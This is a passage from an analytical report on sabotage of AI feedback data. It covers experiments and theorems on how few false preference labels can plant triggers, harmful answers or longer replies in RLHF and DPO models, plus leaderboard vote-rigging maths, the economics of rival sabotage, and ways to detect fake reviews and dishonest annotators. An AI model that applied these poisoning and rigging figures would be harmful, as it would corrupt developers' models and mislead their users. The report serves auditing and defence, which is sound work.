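| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 7 billion | Harmful answers | Yes | 0.5%, chosen | About as harmful as 4% at random, on one measure |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 7 billion | Harmful answers | No | 25%, chosen | About as harmful as 50% at random |
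| Kusaka and colleagues | Up to 13 billion | Longer answers | No | 5%, chosen | Answers 25% to 163% longer |

### Why half a percent can be enough

A false label does the most damage where few honest labels contradict it. In the trigger experiments, no honest annotator had seen the trigger, so the 212 false labels, 0.5% of the dataset, were the only evidence of how to answer when it appeared. Without a trigger, the saboteur has to outweigh honest labels on the same kinds of question, which helps explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 25% instead of 0.5%.

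The same reasoning applies to unusual subjects. Suppose 2,000 of a developer's 200,000 labels concern one rare programming language. A saboteur who reversed 200 of them would corrupt 0.1% of the dataset but 10% of the labels on that language. By the formula for random reversals, the developer would need 56% more labels on that language to recover the lost precision, and a saboteur who reversed only majority votes would do more harm. An auditor assessing a model's exposure should therefore calculate the largest share of labels that one participant could supply on each subject, as well as in the whole dataset.

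Ordinary users' ratings can be powerful for the same reason. Other users are unlikely to have rated answers about the made-up facts that Hillel and colleagues planted this way, so there was presumably little honest feedback to correct them. Teaching a model that a well-known competitor's product is bad would be harder if many other users were asking about it and rating the answers honestly.

The faults that a rival company could plant with the least false feedback are those that customers seldom encounter, so they would lose the developer little business. A fault in a more popular subject could drive away more customers, but the saboteur would have to outweigh more honest labels.

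### What the theorems prove

Mathematical work on the problem seems to contradict the experiments. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many false comparisons an attacker would have to add to a set of honest ones to impose a complete policy, meaning a specification of how likely the model is to give each answer to each question. For a chatbot trained by RLHF that answers one question at a time, one of their results is approximately

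false comparisons ≤ 3.6 × (λw² + 2wn)

where n is the number of honest comparisons, w is the strength of the reward that the attacker needs the reward model to learn, and λ is a training setting that keeps rewards small. If w is 0.1 and λ is small enough to ignore, the limit is about 0.72n. Against 200,000 honest comparisons, the attacker would add about 144,000 false ones.

An inequality from Nika and colleagues gives an amount of false data that is enough for an attack to succeed. A cleverer attack might succeed with far less, so the inequality doesn't conflict with an experiment in which 0.5% was enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* misreads the result as showing that an attacker needs false data in proportion to the honest data.

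Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum, but only for DPO. It has the form

false comparisons ≥ T − n

where T grows with the distance between the starting model and the one the attacker wants. Honest comparisons count against the minimum because they might happen to push the model in the attacker's direction. If T is 50,000 and the developer has 10,000 honest comparisons, the attacker needs at least 40,000 false ones. If the developer has 200,000, the formula gives a negative number and rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the result is empty in such cases. It would rule out cheap sabotage only for a developer with few labels, facing an attacker who wanted a very different model.

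They also conclude that DPO should resist attack better than RLHF as the attacker's target gets further from the starting model, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO easier to corrupt. The theoretical comparison relies on the same minimum, so we can conclude little from it about a developer with plenty of honest data.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves a more useful minimum, for an attacker who can reverse existing labels but not add new ones. In a simplified form of DPO, each reversal changes the total push on the model by a fixed amount, never more than 2β. If the honest data push the model away from the attacker's target with a force G, the attacker must cancel that force, or all of it except a small tolerance ε:

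reversals ≥ (G − ε) / 2β

If β is 0.1 and G is 40, for example, an attack needs at least 200 reversals to hit its target exactly. Whether 200 are enough depends on the directions in which the available labels push. For some datasets, the theory can rule out every attack of a given size.

This formula helps reconcile the theorems with the experiments. When many honest comparisons contradict the attacker's aim, each one adds to G, so the number of reversals has to grow with the dataset. When hardly any relate to that aim, as with a trigger, G can stay small however large the dataset becomes. The published tests of this theory are tiny, with seven reversals among 50 comparisons and ten among 401, and the researchers built each problem so that a solution existed. The tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how many reversals a commercial chatbot could withstand.

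The theorems and the experiments therefore differ mainly in what the attacker wants. Nika and colleagues give their attacker more power than a real saboteur would have, including full knowledge of the system and the ability to produce any answers the attack requires. But that attacker wants to dictate everything the model does. The experimenters wanted only one kind of harmful answer, one brand name or longer replies, and didn't mind what else the model did. Among the experiments, the attacker's access matters more than the goal. The lowest figure, 0.5% for a complete chatbot, came from an attacker who had the developer's full dataset and a copy of the model.

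### Changing a ranking takes fewer steps

On a voting leaderboard, a false vote enters the score directly. Arena's scale works so that a model 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating it. Suppose a model has won half of its n contests against equally strong opponents, and a saboteur adds k false losses. Its rating falls by about

400 × log₁₀(1 + 2k/n)

With 10,000 honest votes, the model lost 3.4 points after 100 false losses and 32 points after 1,000. If the models below it were spaced three points apart, it would drop one place in the first case and ten in the second. A new model with 1,000 votes would lose 32 points after 100 false losses.

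Simulations of the real site give figures of the same order. Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new ones could improve a model's rank. The researchers who worked with Arena's developers estimated that altering the leaderboard would take about a thousand votes. The live site has checks on voters, so neither figure means that a few hundred votes would be enough there.

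Someone who rigs a ranking also has advantages over someone who sabotages training data. Because the ranking is public, the rigger can see whether the votes are working and stop once it has changed enough. The saboteur may wait months for the developer to release a model, and even then can't easily tell whether the false labels caused a fault. The rigger also needs to change only one number, while the saboteur needs the model to generalize from the falsely labeled answers to others that no annotator saw.

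However, a ranking is easier to repair than a model. The site can delete the false votes and recalculate the scores in minutes. Deleting false labels from a dataset does not fix a model that has already learned from them, so the developer has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

### How far these results apply to commercial models

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 13 billion or fewer. The researchers trained these open models themselves, usually on a single public dataset and with a known method. A commercial developer may combine preference labels with automatic tests and other rewards, and train in several stages. Any of these differences could weaken a planted fault, but they could also create more ways to plant one. The results on model size were mixed, so we can't predict from them what would happen in a much larger system.

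Most of the experiments also started with the false data already in the training set. They left out the interviews, test questions and per-user limits that a saboteur would have to get past, and most of the checks a developer might make afterwards. A finding that 0.5% was enough therefore refers to the false labels that remain after such screening. If a developer removed four-fifths of a saboteur's labels, the saboteur would have to submit about five times as many.

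Another limitation is that many of the attackers in these studies wanted something of little use to a competitor. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers suits someone who plans to use the model for harm, whereas a rival company would want to disappoint its competitor's ordinary customers without the developer finding out why. Longer answers are probably the nearest equivalent in these experiments, since they could irritate users without looking like sabotage. The failed attempts to implant criticism of Pfizer, Coca-Cola and Shell suggest that harming a competitor's reputation through a chatbot is harder than improving one's own. None of these experiments measured whether customers would stop using the damaged model, which is the result a rival would want.

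## Estimating what a rival would pay

A large AI developer would probably lose money by sabotaging a competitor's feedback. Suppose the competitor has annual revenue of $10 billion and the sabotage reduces it by 0.1% for three months, a loss of $2.5 million. The attacker might gain about $375,000. If exposure would cost the attacker $5 billion, a 1-in-13,000 chance of getting caught would cancel that gain. Small companies, dishonest employees and gamblers have much less to lose if exposed.

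There appears to be no published estimate of what an AI company would pay to spoil a rival's feedback. *AI Economics* (2026) covers what poisoning costs the victim and how much the victim should spend on prevention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage annotators to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a finding that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a public image dataset for about $60. That is the cost of an attack, but what a company would pay for one depends on the benefit it expects. The alternative to a published estimate is to build one from its parts, using assumptions where nobody has measurements.

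### From lost customers to a price per label

The attacker's gain depends on four things:

gain = victim's lost revenue × share of it that reaches the attacker × profit margin × chance that the false data survive filtering

Against this, the attacker has to set the risk of exposure:

expected loss = tracing probability × (penalty + lost reputation)

The attacker would pay at most the gain minus the expected loss. Dividing that amount by the number of false labels needed gives the highest price it would pay for each one.

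The victim's lost revenue depends on how many customers leave and how long they stay away, and neither may be closely related to how badly the model performs in tests. Some of those customers will go to a third company or stop using chatbots. The profit margin here is what the attacker keeps from an additional sale after paying to serve that customer, so a company can have a healthy margin even if it loses money overall.

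Filtering out an attacker's labels reduces the attacker's gain but not necessarily the expected loss. The attacker still risks exposure even if the labels never reach training, because finding them may prompt an investigation. Mayzlin and colleagues regard exposure as the main cost of false reviews in general, since it can bring fines, lawsuits and sanctions from the review site.

### Two neighbouring hotels

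In an appendix to their hotel study, Mayzlin and colleagues model two competing hotels at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly between them. Each customer weighs the hotels' prices, apparent quality and distance. A hotel's apparent quality is its real quality, plus its own false praise, minus its competitor's false criticism.

One unit of false criticism moves 1/(2t) of all customers to the attacker, where t measures how strongly customers prefer the closer hotel. If each pays a price p, the attacker gains p/(2t). The model leaves out the cost of serving guests, so the price is also the profit. Each further unit of sabotage costs more than the last, because a hotelier can write one fake review in their own style but has to disguise the thirtieth. The hotel stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives

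sabotage = p / (2γt)

where γ is the damage to the hotel if it gets caught. Doubling that damage halves the sabotage. The formula for self-promotion is the same, with its own figure for the damage. With only two hotels, praise and criticism therefore attract customers equally well, and a hotel will use more of whichever is less risky.

In this model, some sabotage is always profitable because the first tiny amount carries almost no risk. In reality, a single traced review can expose a hotel, so even the first one can be unprofitable if the expected loss is large enough. The model's customers also know that hotels cheat and correctly discount the reviews. Hotels still cheat because customers would discount an honest hotel's reviews too and think it worse than it is. A chatbot's customers can't protect themselves by discounting, because sabotage makes the answers themselves worse.

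To put numbers on the hotel case, take a victim with 120 TripAdvisor reviews averaging 3.52 stars, the averages in the study. Six false one-star reviews would lower its rating to 3.40. The other inputs are assumptions. The victim earns $2 million a year, and a full star is worth 5% of revenue, so it loses 0.6%, or $12,000 over a year. The hotel next door wins half of that business and keeps half of the money as profit. The reviews have a 50% chance of surviving TripAdvisor's checks. The attacker's gain is then

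$12,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $1,500

Suppose the tracing probability is 1%, and exposure would cost the attacker $50,000 for each hotel it owns. The table compares an owner of one hotel with an owner of 41, the number Archon Hospitality had in the study.

| | Owner of one hotel | Owner of 41 hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from six false reviews | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Cost of exposure | $50,000 | $2,050,000 |
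| Expected loss | $500 | $20,500 |
| Willingness to pay | $1,000 | Less than nothing |
| Highest price per review | $167 | None |
| Tracing probability that cancels the gain | 3% | 0.07% |

The contrast fits the finding that hotels with large owners did little harm to their neighbours' ratings. Mayzlin and colleagues noticed people on a freelancing site offering to write hotel reviews, positive or negative, for $5. On these assumptions, the owner of a single hotel would be willing to pay over 30 times that price, so the cost of the reviews would hardly discourage sabotage.

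### Raising a rival's costs

Sabotage could also benefit a company by raising its competitor's costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive a competitor out, in exchange for uncertain profits later. A firm that raises its competitor's costs can profit immediately, even if the competitor survives, because the competitor will sell less or charge more. It also doesn't need large financial reserves.

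Salop and Scheffman consider a dominant firm facing many small ones. The strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's own average cost. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

increase in the small firms' marginal cost / (1 + D / ((1 − σ) × S))

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, σ is the dominant firm's market share, and D and S measure how strongly buyers and the small firms respond to price. If σ is 60%, D is 1 and S is 2, adding $1 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by 44 cents. The dominant firm profits if the strategy costs it less than 44 cents a unit.

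False labels are a poor way to do this. If a saboteur reversed 5% of a developer's 200,000 labels at random, the developer would need about 47,000 more to recover the lost precision, which would cost $470,000 at an assumed $10 each. The developer would pay that once, however many customers it had. Answering one more question would cost the same as before, so the developer would have no reason to charge more or serve fewer people. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory deals with variable costs, which rise with output.

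A one-off cost can still help a rival if it delays a release or drives a weak competitor out of business. But $470,000 is only about 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, so sabotage has to drive away customers to be worth much.

### When one result decides a lot

Economists also study sabotage in contests, where a prize depends on who does best. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, examined workers whose pay depends on how they compare with their colleagues. Such workers have a reason to undermine one another, and narrowing the gap in pay weakens it. According to a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a contestant will add sabotage until

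increase in the chance of winning × (winner's prize − loser's prize) = cost of the additional sabotage

An AI company could face a large gap of this kind when a customer tests two models and gives the better one the whole contract. Suppose the contract would earn the winner $500 million in profit. Sabotage that raised the attacker's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $500,000, more than the $375,000 the attacker might gain from three months of its target's ordinary lost business. An auditor should look especially closely at feedback that could affect a major trial or product launch.

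Most of the evidence that people respond to these incentives comes from laboratories and sport, because businesses seldom record sabotage. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and committed more fouls. When a 2009 rule change let judo competitors use one illegal defensive tactic without penalty, such tactics became more common. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe one business case from the 1890s, when the owner of the National Cash Register Company sent salesmen to follow his competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders.

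Saboteurs usually attack the strongest contestant. Judo competitors, for example, used illegal tactics more often against higher-ranked opponents. When there are three or more contestants, the strongest is also the one saboteurs most need to stop. This suggests that the developer with the best model has the most reason to worry about false feedback.

### Why more competitors mean less sabotage

As on Amazon, an attacker has to share the customers its victim loses with any other competitors. With three equal companies, it can expect to gain half of them, and with six, only a fifth. The economist Kai Konrad similarly argued in 2000 that working harder improves a contestant's chances against everyone, while sabotage improves them only against its target.

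Election advertising is a good test because researchers can count the attacks. *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, by Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, studied television advertisements in American primaries for the House, the Senate and state governorships. An advertisement was more than twice as likely to be negative in a race with two serious candidates as in a race with more. Doubling the number of candidates reduced the share of negative advertisements by about 20% to 45%, depending on which candidates counted as serious. Purely negative advertisements almost disappeared in races with five or more.

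Gandhi and colleagues found that two-candidate races were still more negative after accounting for incumbents, the closeness of the race, the state and the time left before the vote. The difference shrank to about 10% when they compared races that were similar in other respects. Candidates in crowded races might also hold back to avoid making many enemies within their party. But even after one candidate had run a negative advertisement, an opponent replied with another in 51% of two-candidate races and only 21% of three-candidate ones.

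*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, by Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, reports an experiment that measured how much a candidate gains when one rival attacks another. One of the two challengers to the mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, Italy, took part in 2015. The challenger's volunteers took a positive message to a third of the town's 55 precincts and an attack on the mayor to another third, and stayed away from the rest. The attack raised the other challenger's vote share by 3.7 percentage points. In a separate survey about an invented election, an attack raised the uninvolved candidate's share by 17.1 points, barely hurt its target and reduced support for the attacker.

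Part of that result doesn't apply to secret sabotage. Voters can see who is behind a negative advertisement and punish the candidate, while a company that plants false labels suffers a backlash only if somebody traces the labels back to it. But a third company can gain the victim's customers whether the attack is public or secret.

Konrad's argument also depends on the attack harming only one opponent. In a laboratory experiment described in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey, each act of sabotage hurt every opponent at once, and the number of contestants made no difference. If an AI company corrupted a labelling firm that all its competitors used but it did not, it would also harm them all at once, and a crowded market would protect them much less.

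### Two AI developers

Suppose a developer earning $10 billion a year loses 0.1% of its revenue for three months, or $2.5 million. The attacker captures 30% of that and makes a 50% profit on it. If all the false data survive filtering, the gain is

$2.5 million × 0.30 × 0.50 = $375,000

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the 30% allows for several competitors and for customers who give up on chatbots.

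If exposure would cost the attacker $5 billion in penalties, lost customers and other damage to its reputation, the attack breaks even at a tracing probability of

$375,000 / $5 billion = 0.0075%

or about one in 13,000. At any higher probability, the attack would lose money even if the labels were free.

Suppose the attack requires 10,000 false labels, 5% of the developer's 200,000. If the attacker had no chance of being traced, it could pay up to $37.50 per label. If the chance of being traced were 0.005%, the expected loss would be $250,000 and the highest price would fall to $12.50. Both would be generous bribes, since an annotator who compared one pair of answers a minute would earn $2,250 an hour at the first price and $750 at the second.

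But any bribed annotator could expose the attacker. If the attacker needed ten of them, each one's chance of doing so would have to be less than about 1 in 130,000. Few executives could be that sure of ten people, even colleagues.

The largest developers now earn much more than $10 billion a year. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion a year, and *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same level two months later. If OpenAI were the victim and the other inputs stayed the same, the attacker would gain about $1.9 million and the break-even tracing probability would be 0.0375%. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year, so with Anthropic as the victim those figures would rise to about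 $3 million and 0.06%.

Parekh calls the competition a two-horse race. If that is right, each company might capture 60% of the other's lost business instead of 30%, which would double the gain again. But Parekh also values each company at about $1.2 trillion, and the assumed $5 billion cost of exposure is only 0.4% of that. If exposure reduced the attacker's value by 5%, the attacker would lose $60 billion, and even a $6 million gain would be worth the risk only if the chance of being traced were at most 0.01%.

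### Which assumptions matter most

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the gain, so the inputs with the widest range of plausible values matter most. The table again uses the victim with $10 billion in revenue and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Attacker's gain | Break-even tracing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue lost | 0.01% to 1% | $37,500 to $3.75 million | 0.00075% to 0.075% |
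| Duration of the loss | One week to one year | $29,000 to $1.5 million | 0.0006% to 0.03% |
| Share that reaches the attacker | 10% to 60% | $125,000 to $750,000 | 0.0025% to 0.015% |
| Profit margin | 25% to 75% | $188,000 to $563,000 | 0.004% to 0.011% |
| Chance of surviving filtering | 10% to 100% | $37,500 to $375,000 | 0.00075% to 0.0075% |
| Cost of exposure | $50 billion to $500 million | $375,000 | 0.00075% to 0.075% |

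The revenue lost and the cost of exposure matter most, since each could plausibly vary a hundredfold. Duration comes next. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within a week, which suggests that three months is a high estimate for an obvious fault. But customers who switch may not come back when the developer repairs the model.

If every input to the gain were at its highest value, the attacker would gain $45 million. If exposure cost $5 billion, a 0.9% chance of being traced would still cancel that gain. If exposure cost $500 million, the break-even chance would be 9%, and a company might reasonably decide that it could sabotage a rival without being caught. The argument that large developers wouldn't attempt sabotage therefore depends mainly on how much exposure would cost them.

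What a rival would pay also depends on whether its executives believe they could be caught. An executive who is certain that nobody will find out expects to lose nothing, whatever the real probability of being traced. A developer that can trace false labels should therefore let its competitors know, at least in general terms.

### Who has less to lose

A small entrant has much less to lose than an established developer. Suppose it is worth $2 million and would capture 1% of the victim's lost revenue. It would gain $12,500, and the attack would break even at a tracing probability of about 0.6%, roughly 80 times the figure for the large developer. But the gain would cover at most $1.25 for each of the 10,000 labels, which makes expensive annotators hard to bribe. Small entrants are therefore more likely to use free or cheap routes, such as product ratings and public votes.

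An employee of a large developer may have different interests from the company. Suppose a manager will receive a $100,000 bonus if the company's model beats a competitor's, and sabotage would raise the chance of that by ten percentage points. The manager would gain $10,000 on average and risk, say, $2 million in future earnings, so the break-even probability is 0.5%. This calculation leaves out the company's potential $5 billion loss, which the manager wouldn't bear. Lazear's argument about pay applies here, since a smaller bonus for beating a competitor would make cheating less attractive.

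Labelling firms have more to lose. Based on its results for the first half of 2026, Mercor keeps roughly $370 million a year from its sales to AI developers after paying its contractors. If a rival offered such a firm a bribe equal to the rival's entire $375,000 gain, and exposure would cost the firm a year of that income, the firm could expect to lose money by accepting if the chance of being traced were above 0.1%. A struggling supplier with few customers would be easier to bribe.

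A gambler can profit from false votes without winning any customers. Suppose a bet pays $50,000 if a particular model tops a voting leaderboard, and false votes would raise the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. The votes are worth $25,000 to the gambler, or $25 each if it takes 1,000 of them. If exposure would cost the gambler $100,000, a 25% chance of exposure would cancel the expected gain.

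| Possible saboteur | Assumed gain | Assumed cost of exposure | Break-even tracing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $375,000 | $5 billion | 0.0075% |
| Labelling firm | $375,000 | $370 million | 0.1% |
| Employee of a large developer | $10,000 | $2 million | 0.5% |
| Small entrant | $12,500 | $2 million | 0.6% |
| Gambler | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% |

Some attackers would corrupt data without expecting to make money, and a commercial calculation can't predict what they would spend. *Data poisoning for dummies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions insiders who act for ideological causes, and an annotator might also resent an employer. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from nastiness, citing experiments in which people destroyed others' money for no material benefit. Governments may have strategic motives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests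 a state could covertly use insiders to tamper with a rival's training data so that the finished AI performs poorly.

### Better uses of the money

Even a developer that could safely sabotage a competitor would have to compare sabotage with other uses of the money. If the attacker also earned $10 billion a year at a 50% margin, it could match the $375,000 gain by increasing its own annual revenue by 0.0075%. Improving its own chatbot's answers could attract customers from every competitor, as well as people who had never used a chatbot, with no risk of punishment.

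Buying honest data is the most direct alternative to an attack. *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (2019) models two firms that must decide whether to buy more data when their market shares depend on how their models compare. In such a market, a firm can win the same customers by improving its own model as by damaging its competitor's. At $10 each, $375,000 would buy 37,500 honest labels, almost four times the number of false labels in the attack. The developer would also own the honest labels and could reuse them.

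A company could instead sign exclusive contracts with the best annotators, which would improve its own data and make its competitors' data more expensive. Salop and Scheffman list exclusive dealing among the ways to raise rivals' costs, though competition authorities may object. A developer can also test several versions of a model on Arena's leaderboard to find the one that voters like best, without casting any false votes.

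Copying is another option for a company that has fallen behind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes model stealing, in which an attacker reconstructs a model through the interface its developer provides to customers. Copying may break the developer's terms of service and risks exposure, but it gives the copier a better product. It also conflicts with sabotage, because a company that copied a model it had already corrupted could copy the faults too. Contest theory predicts that weaker competitors will attack the leader, but they also have the most to gain from copying it.

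Rapid growth makes sabotage look even less worthwhile. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August. At that pace, the two companies took less than an hour to add $10 million in annualized revenue, as much as the victim loses in the example. But growth can stop. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat from late September to the end of November, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below its own projections. A company that can no longer find enough new customers has more reason to take a competitor's.

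## Detecting false feedback

Review sites remove millions of fake reviews a year, and they increasingly detect them from how accounts behave rather than from the text of the reviews. AI developers can check annotators in a similar way, but they have more trouble telling fraud from honest disagreement. If 1% of labels are false, a filter that catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will discard more than five honest labels for every false one.

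### How review sites screen

Software first screens every review submitted to Tripadvisor. In 2024 it passed 87.8%, rejected 7.3% and flagged 4.9% for human moderators, according to Tripadvisor. The moderators checked 4.2 million reviews, some after publication, although the software had flagged only about 1.5 million.

Tripadvisor members can also dispute reviews. They disputed 244,000 in 2024, and the site removed 28% of those, or about 68,000, NBC DFW reports. Even if all the removed reviews were fake, they would make up only 2.5% of the 2.7 million fakes that Tripadvisor stopped or removed that year. An AI developer can expect even less help from complaints because its labels are private.

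Detection software learns from examples, but a site seldom knows that a particular review is fake. Tripadvisor's investigators obtain known fakes by posing as brokers, the middlemen who sell fake reviews. When a writer posts a first paid review for them, the company collects hundreds of data points about it and uses them to find the writer's earlier work. Yelp's staff also infiltrate online groups where people trade or sell reviews. In 2025 Yelp closed nearly 2,000 accounts linked to review exchange rings and other suspicious activity.

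Other large sites also rely mainly on software. Amazon analyses thousands of data points before a review appears, using records that go back to 1995. When Google Maps detects a spike in spam reviews of a business, it removes them, pauses new reviews and alerts the owner, as Samantaray (2026) explains in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*. A developer that trains on thumbs ratings could similarly set aside the ratings on a subject when their number suddenly surges.

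Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies, credits its AI models with removing 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, more than one in ten of the reviews it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). In 2024, it removed 4.5 million and caught 90% of them automatically. 9colonne's *Trustpilot AI powered software scores major win against fake reviews* reports that Trustpilot spent more than $50 million, or about $11 for each one removed.

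| Site | Year | Reviews received | Blocked, removed or set aside | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million fakes | 8.7% |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million fakes | 7.4% |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | Not stated | 7.8 million fakes | More than 10% |
| Yelp | 2025 | 22 million | 17% not recommended, 11% removed by staff | 28% |
| Google Maps | 2025 | About 1.3 billion | 292 million that broke any of its rules | About 22% |
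| Amazon | 2025 | Not stated | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes | Unknown |

These shares don't show which site has the most fakes or the best filter, partly because the sites count different things. Yelp's 11% includes everything posted by accounts it closed, and about two-thirds of the accounts it closed in 2025 belonged to fake airline phone-support schemes. Trustpilot's total rose by 73% in a year. The company says fake reviews are becoming more common, but a better filter would also have raised the total. None of these figures includes the fakes a site missed.

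### What gets through

Buying fake reviews is one way to learn what a filter misses. In 2022 Which? invented a company called Gold Lion Labs and paid a broker to have it praised. Walsh reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that Google published 19 of the reviews within a week and Trustpilot published 19 within three weeks. The Trustpilot reviews gave the company a score of 4.6 in a category that averaged 3.6. Two reviewers on Trustpilot posted the same sentence in French, which translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

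The sites have changed their systems since then, but the trade continues. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes black markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that operate openly, often through Facebook. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) used only public data to look for signs of organised recruitment in Amazon reviews. The method found 92.2% of the reviewers the researchers already knew from recruitment campaigns. In Amazon's reviews up to 2023, it placed about one in eight verified five-star reviews in groups that looked recruited.

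A suspicious group can include some honest customers, so this doesn't mean that one in eight was fake. But of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that the researchers had separately seen in Facebook recruitment groups. People without access to Amazon's private data could therefore identify a good deal of what its filters had let through.

### Why behaviour matters more than wording

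Fraudsters can easily change the wording of a review. AI has also made polished writing a poor sign of fraud. Becky Foley of Tripadvisor says most AI-written reviews on the site come from real travellers who wanted help with their writing. Tripadvisor removes the AI-written reviews it finds, but it doesn't assume they are all fraudulent.

Behaviour is harder to change. A broker has a limited number of reviewers and makes money by using them repeatedly, so the same accounts keep turning up together. The 19 Facebook profiles that praised Gold Lion Labs had reviewed 168 other businesses in common. One person had reviewed a mechanic in west London, a wheel repair service in Texas and a bail bondsman in Connecticut.

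Research for the British government found that clustering of review activity was the best predictor of fake reviews, according to Which?'s *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*. Large sites have also come to look mostly at how a reviewer's behaviour differs from the norm. They publish few details, to avoid helping fraudsters. Which? points out that this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the filters work or are biased against certain customers.

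Some of the profiles that praised Gold Lion Labs had also attacked a real business. Its owner, a sole trader, received 11 negative reviews on two dates, and his rating fell from five stars to below three. A site that looks for paid praise, which is more common than sabotage, may therefore also find saboteurs.

### Finding buyers through the reviewers they share

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used this overlap to detect sellers who buy fake reviews. The study covered the roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook, plus 2,714 competing products. It linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both.

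The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, which shows how often a product's neighbours in this network are also linked to each other. Suppose a kettle shares reviewers with four other products. Those four form six possible pairs, and if three of the pairs also share reviewers, the kettle's coefficient is 0.5. If the kettle's reviews are genuine, its reviewers come from among millions of shoppers, so its neighbours should have few reviewers in common. Sellers who buy reviews draw on the same small pool of people, so their products should have higher coefficients.

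The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of information.

| Information used | Products classified correctly | Buyers caught | Other products cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81% | 75% | 86% |
| Text of the reviews | 77% | 56% | 93% |
| Images | 60% | 34% | 79% |
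| All of these | 86% | 83% | 88% |

Using shared reviewers to detect fake-review buyers worked only slightly better than using ratings and timing, but He and colleagues argue that shared reviewers are much harder to manipulate. The classifier missed 44% of the buyers when it used review text. Sellers of some of the "other products" may also have bought fake reviews without the researchers noticing, so the study may have counted some correct classifications as errors.

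The accuracy depends on how common buyers are. The reported rates imply that about 43% of the products in the test were buyers. On a site where only 5% were buyers, the test based on shared reviewers would flag nearly four honest products for every buyer.

An AI developer would have no list of known saboteurs to train a classifier on, but the researchers also tried sorting products into groups without using any known cases. They divided about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups, and two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. This result is not fully independent, because the researchers identified the suspects with their own classifier, which relied heavily on the same network measures as the grouping did.

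All the observed purchases were of positive reviews. If a broker paid its reviewers to criticise a product, that product would share reviewers with the broker's clients, and the method might mistake the victim for a buyer of reviews. A similar search of preference data could show that certain annotators were acting together, but not who was paying them.

### Checking preference labels

Developers have to judge whether a preference label is false by who gave it, when they gave it and how it compares with other people's choices, because the label contains no text to examine.

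The simplest test is to give annotators questions with known answers. Suppose honest annotators get 5% of them wrong. Out of 50 questions, an honest annotator will miss two or three, while someone who reverses a fifth of their answers will miss 11 or 12. Somebody who lies about only one subject may pass, so the developer should write test questions on the subjects where a fault would drive away the most customers. Most preference questions have no known answer, however, and a test of easy factual questions would show little about judgements of tone or style.

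For those questions, a developer can give the same comparison to several people. Suppose that 73% of people prefer answer A in a typical pair. Two honest annotators will then agree with probability

0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61

An annotator who reversed every label would agree with honest colleagues 39% of the time, and about 21 shared comparisons would be enough to show an agreement rate two standard errors below normal. An annotator who reversed a fifth of their labels would still agree 56% of the time, and reaching the same threshold would take about 530 comparisons. In a project with 300 annotators, about seven honest ones would fall below that threshold by chance.

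Asking the same person the same question twice is less useful against fraud, because a bribed annotator can answer consistently. It also has a drawback, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed many of the majority verdicts in their data.

A developer can also borrow the idea of shared reviewers and look for annotators who often dissent on the same questions. If two people each disagree with the majority on 27% of questions, independently of each other, they should both disagree on about seven of every 100 questions they share. If they both disagree on 20, their dissents are not independent. The cause could be a bribe, but they might also have the same profession or come from the same country.

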